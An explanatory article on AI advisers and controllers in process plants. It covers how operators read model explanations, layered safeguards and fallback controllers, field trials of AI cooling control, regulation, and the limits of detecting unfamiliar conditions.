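A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in the input that would have changed the output. If the pressure drop were 4.5 kPa and the expected values stayed the same, the score would be 11.8 and there would be no alarm. Changing any other single reading would not clear the alarm. The explanation does not tell the operator how to lower the pressure drop, and either repairing a faulty gauge or unclogging a mill could clear the alarm. As a simpler substitute that needs no search, Dix and colleagues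 plot a signal's actual trend beside the trend the model expected.

These methods do not necessarily find the root cause. Lambert (2025), in slides from the German Aerospace Center, points out that they identify the variables that influenced the model at the time of the anomaly, but the cause may lie outside that period. If wet coal entered the bunker three hours before the alarm, an explanation that covers only the last hour will not include it.

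### Why common methods suit plant data poorly

Two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, both work by changing a model's inputs. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each and fits a simple linear formula to the results. SHAP scores each input by its average effect on the output when it is added to different combinations of the other inputs.

An hour of once-a-minute readings is 240 numbers for the four mill signals and 18,000 for 300 signals. Kotriwala and colleagues warn that changing these numbers individually produces unrealistic or even impossible data. For example, one altered copy might have an outlet temperature that drops from 94 to 60 °C for a single minute. The explanation would then depend partly on the model's output for conditions that no plant could produce.

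They also found that the time-series versions of LIME and SHAP typically suited only one signal at a time, whereas plant problems usually involve many. They thought similar cases and typical examples were more promising. They knew of no use of them in the process industry, but the Boxberg dashboard has since provided one.

### What operators made of the explanations

The Boxberg study was part of EXPLAIN, a project that ran from 2022 to 2025 with partners including ABB, the mining company Boliden and the pulp producer Södra. According to ITEA, the European research programme behind it, almost no prototypes existed for process industries when the project began.

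In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) tested a dashboard with eight operators from copper mining and six from pulp making. It forecast either copper recovery or the kappa value, which indicates how much lignin (the substance that binds wood fibres) remains in the pulp. It also showed the accuracy of past forecasts, the weight the model gave each sensor, and plots of the sensor readings.

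Most operators did not understand the display of sensor weights at first, though it did guide them to the sensors they should examine. Those who knew less about AI often thought a high weight meant that the sensor's variable would cause the forecast change. They were puzzled that kappa was important for forecasting kappa, which is unsurprising in statistics but makes little sense if the weights are read as causes. A few thought the model could adjust the process itself. Some also mistook the accuracy ranges for limits the process should stay within. Operators generally did not use those ranges to judge the forecast, even after the researchers explained them.

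*Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the same project, describes a direct test of understanding. The researchers covered a forecast with a piece of paper and asked operators to predict it from the explanations. Only four of 13 relied on the explanations, although the paper's group sizes for this task do not match its list of participants. The others read the process from the sensors they normally use. That is a poor result for the explanations, but an operator who makes an independent forecast can compare it with the model's. All eight copper operators struggled to find the information they wanted, and the dashboard turned out to lack sensors they normally took into account.

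Attribution did much better at the power plant. Dix and colleagues interviewed five operators for about 15 minutes each, and all of them gave the chart of signal contributions the highest rating. This was probably because the chart showed them where to send the field operator, whereas a forecasting model's sensor weights have no such obvious use. Most also rated the comparison of actual and expected trends "absolutely helpful", because their existing screens do not offer it. These ratings are opinions about a demonstration that ran on exported data, so they do not show that the operators would have diagnosed a live fault faster or rejected a false alarm.

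A later dashboard relied more on past cases. Interviews reported in *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, by Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, had shown that pulp operators already search old records, sometimes from a year earlier, for similar situations. When the kappa forecast fell outside the target range of 27 to 32, the new dashboard displayed the five most similar past cases in which kappa had stayed within the range, along with the sensor weights. Four of the five operators who tried it said the combination best helped them understand the forecast, and three chose the past cases alone as the best guide to what to adjust.

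The test had serious flaws, since some sensor names were wrong and all five operators came from one plant. The operators were dissatisfied when an old case did not closely match current readings, and they asked for more context. Their complaint would matter even more in an exceptional event, when even the most similar old cases may differ greatly from current readings, so the screen should also show how much they differ.

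Operators also need to know how uncertain a forecast is, but that is hard to show. The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, reports that operators varied in how well they understood uncertainty bands. In *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*, a master's thesis written with ABB, Ljungberg and Kjellberg (2026) explored this problem with operators who bleach pulp at a Swedish paper mill. They found that the operators handle uncertainty mainly through experience and rules, and that they want to see the reasons for a prediction and the system's past accuracy, which a confidence figure alone would not show.

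### Asking "what if" and changing the answer

Some of the newest designs let operators test planned actions as well as read explanations. *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators* (Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecast graph developed with pulp operators. The operator drags a planned action onto the graph, or an outside influence such as moisture in the wood chips, and the program recalculates the kappa forecast. Changes in pulp cooking can take hours to show their effects, so a trial on screen is much quicker than one in the plant.

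The same step gives the developers information that was missing from the data. The operators had rejected a simpler design of just rating each forecast, because it helped only the AI. The operators at Boxberg feared that "chronic dissenters" might use feedback to mark every anomaly as false until the system stopped showing real ones. The three operators who evaluated the graph liked it, but they worked through scenarios on an interactive mock-up, so the study does not show whether the recalculated forecasts would be right.

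*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes several levels of intervention. Suppose an AI system advises replacing a pump because its pressure is fluctuating. The operator can reject the advice, modify it for this case, or temporarily change the threshold that triggered it. The operator can also test a new threshold against past failures. For example, if six pumps failed after fluctuations of 12, 13, 16, 18, 21 and 24 percent, a threshold of 15 percent instead of 10 would have missed two of them.

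Herrmann wants such changes to expire automatically, so nobody has to remember to restore the normal settings. He also wants them to be exceptions. If operators must constantly correct a system, the company should reconfigure or replace it. In the pump example, the operator has time to experiment because they can keep a spare ready, but an operator facing a fast pressure rise may only have time to reject the advice.

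### Surprise as a signal

*Surprisedness*, a 2022 discussion paper from ZVEI, the German electrical and digital industry association, suggests measuring how surprised the operator is. It draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. People mostly decide the fast way, but something unexpected can make them switch to the slow one. The paper proposes using the level of surprise as a measure of trust and as a trigger for a dialogue in which the operator examines the data and the system's limits, then accepts, rejects or modifies the advice.

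Operators may notice a mismatch that no statistical monitor can detect, because the readings look normal and only the advice looks odd. ZVEI suggests storing the operator's reaction in the Asset Administration Shell, a standard digital description of industrial equipment, so that the system can take it into account. Developers could use these reactions to see where the model and experienced operators most often disagree.

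However, the paper reports no test and gives no method for measuring surprise. Operators could enter their own answer before seeing the recommendation. If an operator expects a feed rate of 80 tonnes an hour, a recommendation of 95 would open the dialogue, but 81 would not. This takes extra time, and the operator may have no firm expectation in an exceptional event. Surprise is also an unreliable sign of error, because wrong advice that matches the operator's own mistake would not surprise them.

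### Clear explanations of wrong models

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still mislead the operator about the plant. Suppose that in the coal mill example, dust has blocked the line to the pressure gauge and wet coal has caused the other unusual readings. The screen will still show the pressure drop as contributing 64 percent of the score, the clogged mill as the closest past case, and a lower pressure drop as a change that would clear the alarm. Because all three explanations use the same false reading, they seem to confirm one another, and a field operator may spend half an hour looking for a clog that doesn't exist.

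What-if tools have the same weakness. In the earlier steam example, suppose the controller is off and an operator asks what one more unit of steam would do. The formula T = −0.22u will predict a fall of 0.22 degrees, but the real temperature will rise by 2 degrees. A graph of the predicted fall would make the wrong advice easier to understand and probably more convincing.

The guidebook notes that operators often do not distinguish the model from its explanation, so a clear display may lead them to trust the model more than they should. Kotriwala and colleagues also cite an experiment in which more transparency seemed to make people worse at spotting a large mistake, apparently because of information overload.

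Defenders of explanations can reply that the same wrong answer without an explanation would give the operator less to check. The coal mill screen shows that the pressure gauge is the main source of the alarm, so a field operator can compare the gauge with a second instrument before opening the mill. At Texas City, advice that listed the faulty level transmitter as its source and let operators exclude it could have directed them to the flows into and out of the tower instead.

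## The case for limits on the AI and an independent fallback

Even an operator who questions recommendations carefully can accept a wrong one. Control engineers and functional-safety engineers, who design the systems that keep equipment from hurting people, therefore assume that the AI will sometimes be wrong and that nobody will notice in time. They try to design the plant so that these mistakes do little harm.

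Limiting the AI and providing an independent fallback requires less knowledge than the other remedies. Engineers don't have to imagine every rare event or detect every unfamiliar one, and the operator doesn't have to find the error. A limit on a setpoint works the same way whether a bad recommendation comes from a poor model, a failed sensor or a software bug. It is also simple enough to test thoroughly, unlike a neural network.

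Safety engineers express the benefit as a frequency. Suppose that an AI adviser would push a plant towards a dangerous state once a year. A conventional controller fails to correct this one time in ten, and the safety instrumented system then fails one time in 100. The expected frequency of an accident is

1 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000 a year,

or once in 1,000 years. The one in ten is a customary figure. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, lets engineers credit an ordinary control system with reducing a risk by a factor of ten at most. The AI's quality still matters, because an adviser that made ten times as many dangerous mistakes would cause an accident once in 100 years. The multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently of one another.

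### The layers, from advice to shutdown

The operator's decision to accept or reject advice is the outermost layer. Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) describes a current assistant for the company's Ovation control platform that leaves this decision to the operator. The assistant answers questions from manuals and the system's history, shows the supporting evidence and does not change the control logic. Emerson argues that taking control away from operators adds unnecessary risk, though it is promoting its own product. This layer fails whenever a busy operator accepts wrong advice.

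Limits reduce the damage when an operator accepts bad advice. A control system might accept a feed setpoint only between 70 and 90 tonnes an hour, and change it by no more than 2 tonnes an hour every ten minutes. The rate limit gives the plant time to respond. The steam adviser described earlier recommended 4.5 more units of steam for a product that was 1 degree too hot, which would have made it 10 degrees too hot. With a limit of one unit per step, the product would have been 3 degrees too hot after the first step, and the operator could have seen the temperature moving the wrong way before adding more steam.

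Separate limits on each variable still allow bad combinations, such as a high feed rate with little steam. Engineers therefore add checks that must pass before the control system carries out an action. At Texas City, a check comparing the flows into and out of the tower could have stopped the feed automatically. Checks vary widely in value, though. In *OperAItor*, checking an LLM's actions in a simulator barely reduced the number of stopped runs.

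A watchdog is a timer that detects when the AI stops sending signals. The AI sends a new signal in every cycle, and if none arrives for two cycles, for example, the local control system stops using the AI. Similar checks apply to measurements. A reading with an old time stamp is stale, and one that has not changed for ten minutes, even in its last decimal place, may also be stale. Software often fills a short gap by reusing the last value, but if a temperature can rise by 0.5°C a minute, a value from ten minutes ago may be 5°C too low.

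A conventional controller takes over when any of these safeguards rejects the AI's output or a monitor detects unfamiliar conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which engineers have specified that a system should work. Outside that domain, the system's safety guarantees do not hold. But a rare condition can lie inside the domain and still be almost absent from the training data, so a switch based only on the plant's official operating limits would miss it.

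The safety instrumented system is the last layer of protection, and the AI must not be able to change its thresholds or bypass a trip. Engineers try not to rely on it for everyday mistakes, because every trip leads to a risky restart.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

Runtime assurance means monitoring a complex controller while it runs and replacing it with a simpler one before it can cause harm. The best-known version is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines a high-performance controller, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a program that switches between them. This program checks whether the simple controller could still keep the plant within its limits if it took over, not whether the AI's action is a good one. The AI stays in control as long as this check passes.

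Suppose a reactor must not exceed 95°C. Tests show that after the conventional controller takes over, the temperature keeps rising by 0.5°C a minute for 10 minutes and then falls, because extra cooling takes time to work. The program must therefore switch to that controller by 90°C to leave room for the 5°C rise. If the sensor can be wrong by 1°C, the program must switch when the reading reaches 89°C, because the true temperature may already be 90°C.

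The calculation so far assumes continuous monitoring. If the program checks only every five minutes, and the temperature can rise by 0.5°C a minute under the AI as well, the reactor can gain another 2.5°C before the next check:

switch temperature = limit − rise after the switch − sensor error − rise before the next check
= 95 − 5 − 1 − 2.5 = 86.5°C.

If a person has to make the switch, the threshold has to be even lower to give them time to notice and act. Bounds on the AI's setpoints help by limiting how fast the AI can heat the reactor between checks. An alarm at 94°C would be much too late, because the reactor would peak at 99°C even with a perfect sensor and an immediate switch.

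Temperature alone may not show whether recovery is possible. If the cooling valve is almost fully open, the conventional controller can add little more cooling, and 89°C may be too late. Engineers therefore try to map every combination of temperature, rate of rise and spare cooling from which the conventional controller can recover. They can calculate this map for a small process whose equations are well known. For a plant with hundreds of signals, they have to estimate it from simulations and leave a wider margin for what the simulations miss.

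The same test can filter advice. Before displaying a recommended setpoint, software can simulate the operator accepting it and check that the conventional controller could still recover.

### Handing over without a jump

Switching from the AI to the conventional controller can itself upset the process. Suppose the AI has opened a cooling valve to 62 percent, while the idle conventional controller has calculated 45 percent. If the conventional controller simply took over, the valve would close by 17 percentage points just when the reactor needed more cooling.

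Many controllers calculate their output in two parts:

valve opening = stored value + gain × (temperature − setpoint).

The stored value builds up slowly from past errors, which lets the controller remove a persistent error. When the controller is idle, the value keeps accumulating errors that the controller cannot correct, and it can drift to an extreme, a problem engineers call windup.

In bumpless transfer, software recalculates the idle controller's stored value in every cycle so that the controller's output matches the valve's actual position. This prevents the valve from jumping when the controller takes over. For example, if the valve is 62 percent open, the temperature is 87°C, the setpoint is 84°C and the gain is 2 percentage points per degree, the 3-degree difference adds 6 percentage points to the output. The software therefore sets the stored value to 56. When the controller takes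 over, it starts at 62 percent and opens the valve further because the reactor is still too hot.

The handover is simpler when the AI supplies only setpoints, because the local controllers keep running. The fallback can start from the AI's last setpoint and move gradually to its own. Going from 88 to 84°C at 0.2°C a minute takes 20 minutes, which is fine after a lost network connection but too slow for a reactor that must start cooling within ten minutes. Engineers should measure the temperature rise after the switch with the gradual handover in place, or use a faster handover in emergencies.

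### AI control of cooling systems

Google's data centres are an early example of these layers in use. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the company began in 2016 with a system that only gave advice. Operators learned some better practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work. By 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly.

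Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and discarded those in which it had low confidence. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen action against its own constraints. If the AI violated a safety constraint, the system automatically returned to a neutral state, and operators could switch to conventional rules at any time. The improvement in energy efficiency grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent after nine months. Gamble and Gao compare these figures with the sites' past performance, not with another controller running under the same conditions.

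A later project with the building-equipment company Trane produced a fuller account and a fairer test. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, put an AI agent in charge of the cooling plants of a university and a mixed-use building with shops, flats and a clinic. The agent set 12 values, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. It chose them every five minutes in several steps:

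- The program generated about 100,000 possible actions that met 59 constraints on the actions themselves. One such constraint kept each chiller's setpoint between 40 and 52°F.
- Ten neural networks predicted energy use and 24 constrained measurements over the next 15 minutes. The program rejected any action that it expected to break a limit.
- Of the remaining actions, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In 5 percent of cases it tried a promising but less certain action to gather data.
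- The building's own control system ran further safety checks and could change the action before passing it to the equipment.

The program made its predictions pessimistic by adding the standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions to their average. If the limit on a water temperature was 45°F and the average prediction was 44.4°F, an action passed if the standard deviation was 0.5°F but failed if it was 1°F. Fixed rules set the number of chillers to run, because a chiller could not switch on or off more than once in two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

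The conventional controller ran the building by default, and the AI took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the conventional controller automatically if the AI broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or had no permitted action left. Either company could also remove the AI from control if its staff were uncomfortable with the AI's recommendations, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the AI could return.

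For three months at each site, the AI and the conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the AI used 13 percent less energy than the conventional controller in the mixed-use building and 9 percent less at the university, but notes that two field experiments are not a lasting rollout.

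The AI kept measurements such as water temperature within their limits about as often as the conventional controller did, and both sometimes broke them. Luo and colleagues do not report how often control went back to the conventional controller, and they could not test how much each safeguard contributed. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment was near full capacity. A cooling failure is also less dangerous in a building such as a shopping centre, where it causes discomfort, than in a reactor, which can explode if it overheats.

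AI has since begun to control process equipment directly. In 2023 the Japanese company ENEOS Materials formally adopted a reinforcement-learning controller from Yokogawa for a distillation column, after a trial of almost a year. Honeywell's autonomous control room system for Borouge is a more recent project.

### Official guidance on AI in plants

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has endorsed much of the layered approach. It wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with other US agencies and agencies from six other countries. The document asks companies that run critical infrastructure to limit how much the AI controls without a person involved, to be able to return any AI-supported process to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for doing so, for example when the AI's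 performance drops too far. CISA and its partners warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

The guidance also recommends that companies add AI failures to their existing safety and incident procedures, with steps for bypassing or replacing the AI. Operators should keep up their manual skills and learn to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. Vendor contracts should specify when AI features can be disabled and leave that control with the operator.

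All of this is voluntary, and the guidance does not explain how to calculate a threshold. An engineer choosing between 89 and 92°C still needs a model of the reactor and tests of the fallback.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules, but they may not cover many AI systems that advise industrial operators. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes these components as ones that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A system that monitors water pressure is one example. Refineries and chemical works fall outside this category, though AI used there can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product.

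The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. The definition now excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance or performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A setpoint optimiser may or may not be a safety component under this definition. If an independent trip system would stop the optimiser's worst mistakes, a company could argue that the optimiser's failure would not endanger anyone.

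The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a list of examples, uses similar reasoning. It excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines, partly because the existing safety systems remain independent. Other examples are harder to reconcile. The list includes AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but excludes AI that detects them for an operator to check. It also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances, although it accepts that a wrong forecast can affect grid stability. The list refers to draft guidelines that the Commission opened for consultation on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

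As of December 2026, the high-risk rules do not yet apply. The amended Act applies them to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Most of the requirements for machinery will have to come through separate machinery legislation. The technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development.

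Once the rules apply, Article 14 of the Act will require that people be able to override or stop a high-risk system. Under Article 15, backup and fail-safe plans are one way to make such a system robust.

### What tight limits cost

A limit that prevents bad advice can also prevent good advice. In the earlier yield example, the true yield peaks at 25 when the setting x is 5, but the optimiser always recommends the highest x allowed. An upper bound of 3, the highest value in the plant's records, holds the yield at 21, which operators had already achieved without the optimiser. A bound of 4 gives 24, and a bound of 8 gives 16. The best bound is 5, but engineers who knew that would not need the optimiser.

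Gamble and Gao say that Google at first deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range, which reduced savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. In the Trane project, some limits were mistakes. The facility managers had never had to write down all their constraints before, and some combinations left the AI with no permitted action. Luo and colleagues also found that the conventional controller sometimes took actions that the AI's constraints ruled out, so they worked with Trane to relax those constraints.

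Limits on the rate of change can do the most harm in an emergency. In Alhazmi's simulated plant, an immediate 25 percent cut in production was a reliable response to a lost feed. At a limit of 2 percentage points every ten minutes, that cut would take more than two hours. Allowing fast cuts but only slow increases would not always be safe, because the same cut usually failed after a change in feed composition. Large, fast changes are therefore better left to approved procedures for specific faults, as in Alhazmi's design.

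### When the fallback fails too

A fallback that uses the same sensors as the AI can fail along with it. If the reactor's temperature sensor reads 6°C too low, the program will switch at a reading of 89°C when the true temperature is already 95°C, and the reactor will peak at 100°C. A shared sensor also invalidates the estimate of one accident in 1,000 years. If the conventional controller and the safety instrumented system both rely on one sensor, and that sensor is wrong in one dangerous situation out of 100, accidents will happen at least once in 100 years.

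A miscalibrated sensor can also hide a violated limit. In the Trane project, the water leaving a chiller read 2°F warmer on the chiller's own sensor than on the one in the shared supply pipe. The 45°F upper limit applied to the shared sensor, so the AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F. This saved energy, and it kept the water within the limit if the chiller's sensor was the faulty one. But if the shared sensor was at fault, the water was 2°F over the limit even though every check passed.

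Safety instrumented systems have their own sensors for this reason, and a conventional fallback can have them too. A second sensor that works on a different physical principle is better still, because the same dirt or cold is less likely to disable both. But spare equipment also needs maintenance, as the jammed alarm switch at Texas City showed.

Engineers may also have tuned the fallback for normal operation. The figure of 0.5°C a minute came from tests, probably during steady production. With a fouled cooler or an unusually hot feed, the temperature might rise by 0.8°C a minute after the switch. If the reactor switched at a reading of 89°C when its true temperature was 90°C, it would then reach 98°C. During a start-up, operators run many of the loops by hand, so there may be no conventional controller ready to take over.

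Engineers can look for such weaknesses by testing the fallback on the same simulated faults as the AI and stating the conditions in which it works. In the reactor with the faster temperature rise, the switch to the fallback would have to happen by 86°C. If the reactor normally runs at 87°C, that threshold is useless, and the plant needs a stronger fallback, such as stopping the feed.

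## How reliably unfamiliar conditions can be detected

Abstention and automatic fallback both need a monitor that detects when a plant is operating outside the conditions in the model's training data. In published tests, such monitors have performed very well on simulators but much worse on most real equipment.

### Unknown faults in a simulated plant

Many plants switch between operating modes, for example to make a different product or to run at full capacity. A fault can look different in each mode, so a classifier that draws one boundary around all its examples of a fault can also enclose faults it has never seen. The method in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025) avoids this by grouping the examples of each known condition by mode. If a new case is too far from the nearest group, the program labels it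 an unknown fault.

One program for detecting unfamiliar conditions was trained on normal operation and 12 faults of the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, in two operating modes at a time, and tested with a fault left out of the training. It mistook 1.28 percent of the unknown-fault samples for a familiar condition and labelled 1.12 percent of the familiar samples as unknown. Six established methods raised almost as few false alarms, but on average they missed more than half of the unknown-fault samples.

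The six methods' results depended heavily on the fault. When the new fault was the loss of a feed, all six classified more than 90 percent of samples correctly. With another fault, which the simulator lists only as "unknown", some classified less than 55 percent correctly. In their review of detection for safety assurance, Hodge and colleagues call the gap between detecting very unfamiliar and slightly unfamiliar data an open challenge.

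Li and colleagues also tested their program on a small real test rig, where it correctly classified 99.7 percent of samples when the unknown fault was a blocked pump or pipe. That test covered only three conditions, and one of the older methods scored 99.5 percent.

The simulated plant always ran in modes that were also in the training data, so the results are little evidence of how the program would perform during a start-up or with a new product. The researchers measured accuracy and the two error rates, but not how long the program took to recognise a fault. They took a sample every three minutes, or 480 a day, so operators would see about five false alarms a day if the 1.12 percent false alarm rate held in normal production.

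### Results from real plants

The same detectors can score very differently on a simulator and a real plant. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 detectors, 26 of them based on deep learning, on the simulated plant and on a pilot-scale distillation plant in Germany. The pilot plant recorded data from 34 sensors and actuators every 30 seconds. Some faults, such as clogging and operating errors, occurred naturally, and the researchers caused others on purpose.

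The average F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed faults, was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the pilot plant. Even 0.532 may overstate how well the detectors work, because a high F1 score is easier to get when faults are common. If a share p of the data is faulty, a program that flags everything catches every fault, and a share p of its alarms are correct, so its ordinary F1 score is 2p / (1 + p). The table compares that score with the detectors' results.

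| Process | Faulty share of test data | Flagging everything | Average detector | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 25% | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Ethers | 36% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The comparison is rough because Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 that penalises a single alarm covering several faults, so flagging everything would score lower on it. Still, the average detector does not seem to have been much better than no detector on two of the three processes.

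The simulator's score is probably also too high. The simulated faults are mostly sudden steps that last the whole run, and Hartung and colleagues cite a study in which even an untrained neural network scored above 0.93 on the simulator. In the pilot plant, faults developed gradually, the sensors were 5 to 20 times as noisy, and controllers masked faults by compensating. If a heater fouls, for instance, the controller may hold the temperature steady by supplying more heat, so a monitor has to track the heat input as well as the temperature.

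In a more controlled comparison, Blakely of Argonne National Laboratory added disturbances built by the same method to records from the simulated plant and from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium (*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, 2026). With the false-alarm rate fixed in advance, most of the 11 detectors caught fewer of the disturbances on the real loop, and the size of the drop varied widely.

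Hartung and colleagues found that the best deep-learning methods had higher F1 scores than the best simple ones, but in Blakely's study classical statistical methods did better than neural networks. The ranking also depends on the measure, since the simple methods had the highest average area under the precision–recall curve in Hartung and colleagues' supporting tables. The detector that came first on two of the three real processes had ranked 28th of 30 on the simulator by F1. Blakely found that rankings carried over somewhat better than that, but not reliably. A plant therefore can't choose a detector from simulator results alone.

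Researchers have found similar problems elsewhere in industry. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series* (Krasnikov, Meitz and colleagues, 2026) used data from production machinery and reports that detectors validated under simplified conditions often fail to generalise. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) tested 19 detectors on images of manufactured parts and found them less stable than on a standard benchmark. *NoBOOM* (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) released data from several real chemical processes, including one at BASF, because simulated data are generally not an adequate substitute.

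Neither plant comparison covers start-ups. Hartung and colleagues removed them from the data, and Blakely's record of the sodium loop contained none. A monitor should easily detect a start-up, because so many readings are far from their usual values, but those unusual readings would make a new fault during the start-up much harder to detect.

A fault is hardest to detect the first time it occurs. *Few-Shot Adaptation for Anomalous Sound Detection at Low False-Positive Rate* (2026) tested a program that listens for faulty machines. The program scored 23 out of 100 on the precision–recall measure when it had recordings of only healthy machines, and 64 when it also had recordings of a first fault. Exceptional events seldom recur, so a monitor rarely has recordings of an earlier one to work from.

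### False alarms when events are rare

Even a detector with good error rates can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a monitor checks a plant every minute, and the plant has two exceptional events a year that last an hour each. The monitor flags 95 percent of the exceptional minutes and 1 percent of the normal ones. In a year, it flags 0.95 × 120 = 114 exceptional minutes and 0.01 × 525,480 = 5,255 normal ones. The share of flagged minutes that are real is

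114 / (114 + 5,255) = 2.1 percent.

The operator gets about 14 false alarms a day. Catching every exceptional minute would hardly help, because it would raise the share of flagged minutes that are actually exceptional to only 2.2 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would raise that share to 68 percent and leave about one false alarm a week.

Blakely set the false-alarm rate at 0.1 percent, which allows about three false alarms a day with a check every 30 seconds. At that rate, 18 percent of the minutes flagged in the example would be true detections.

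Waiting for a second flag reduces false alarms less than it would if false flags were independent, because a passing disturbance often lasts several minutes. Independent false flags would occur twice in a row in 0.01 percent of cases (1 percent of 1 percent). If half of all false flags are followed by another, the rate is 0.5 percent, and the operator still gets about seven false pairs a day.

Waiting for more evidence also delays the warning. *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) describes a detector that raises an alarm only when the evidence persists. On records of staged attacks on an industrial control testbed, it raised few false alarms but caught only 57 percent of events on average, ranging from 35 to 80 percent across files. It took longer to raise an alarm in the more complex cases. Hartung and colleagues consider some trade-off unavoidable in distillation, where faults develop over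 10 to 60 minutes.

A detection rate per minute can hide this delay. A monitor that flags 57 of the 60 minutes in an event has a rate of 95 percent, whichever three it misses. If it misses the first three, the operator may accept a wrong recommendation before the monitor flags anything.

False alarms do less harm when the system only withholds advice. At a rate of 1 percent, the operator goes without advice for about 14 minutes a day. That loss alone would be easy to tolerate, but the operator also learns that the notice is usually a false alarm. False alarms do more harm with an automatic fallback, because each one switches the plant to another controller. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make operators distrust it. They also object to treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of its safety, because a system that fails 1 percent of the time can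 still cause serious hazards.

### Unfamiliar conditions can be harmless

A new feedstock may be safe, and the model may give the right advice for it. The model can also be wrong in familiar conditions. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that the training data often contain cases the model gets wrong.

The model in an earlier example gave wrong advice for 87 normal hours and 53 of the 88 exceptional hours each year. A perfect detector of exceptional hours would block those 53 hours of wrong advice, but it would also block 35 hours of correct advice and miss the 87 hours of wrong advice during normal production.

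Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that excellent scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, so they want developers to judge monitors by how many wrong predictions the monitors reject. Hodge and colleagues cite a robot that has only seen buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is unfamiliar but irrelevant to avoiding collisions. Similarly, a plant's monitor could ignore an unfamiliar reading that hardly affects the recommended setpoint.

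This is a good reply for minor changes. For a truly new event, however, developers have no examples of the model's errors to tune the monitor on, so unfamiliarity may be the only warning. Supporters of abstention can also argue that a plant using a new feedstock loses the model's advice only temporarily. Engineers can compare the model's predictions with laboratory results during the first runs, then add the feedstock to the training data.

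It isn't always clear what counts as a false alarm. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026), a study of data from EDF, describes a day in March 2007 when a high river flow and then a peak spring tide made clogging likely. Many detectors flagged that day, but no emergency shutdown followed, perhaps because staff had already intervened. The study counts this as a false alarm, though the operators might have been glad of the warning.

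### Normal inputs with a different outcome

Even a perfect input monitor can miss a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, because the change may not show up in any input. For example, if a catalyst loses activity, the yield can fall while the feed rate and reactor temperature remain normal, and the monitor will still classify conditions as familiar.

The best reply is to check outcomes too, either by comparing the plant's response with the prediction, as NAMAC's discrepancy checker does, or by using a physical balance. Suppose a reaction gives off heat, and 20 kilograms of cooling water a second warm by 10 °C as they carry it away. With the same 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram and degree as in the heater example, the reaction is releasing

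20 × 4.2 × 10 = 840 kilowatts.

When the catalyst weakens, the temperature controller cuts the cooling water flow to 16 kilograms a second to keep the reactor at its setpoint. The water still warms by 10 °C, so the heat released has fallen 20 percent, to 672 kilowatts. This drop could reveal the problem hours before a laboratory result does.

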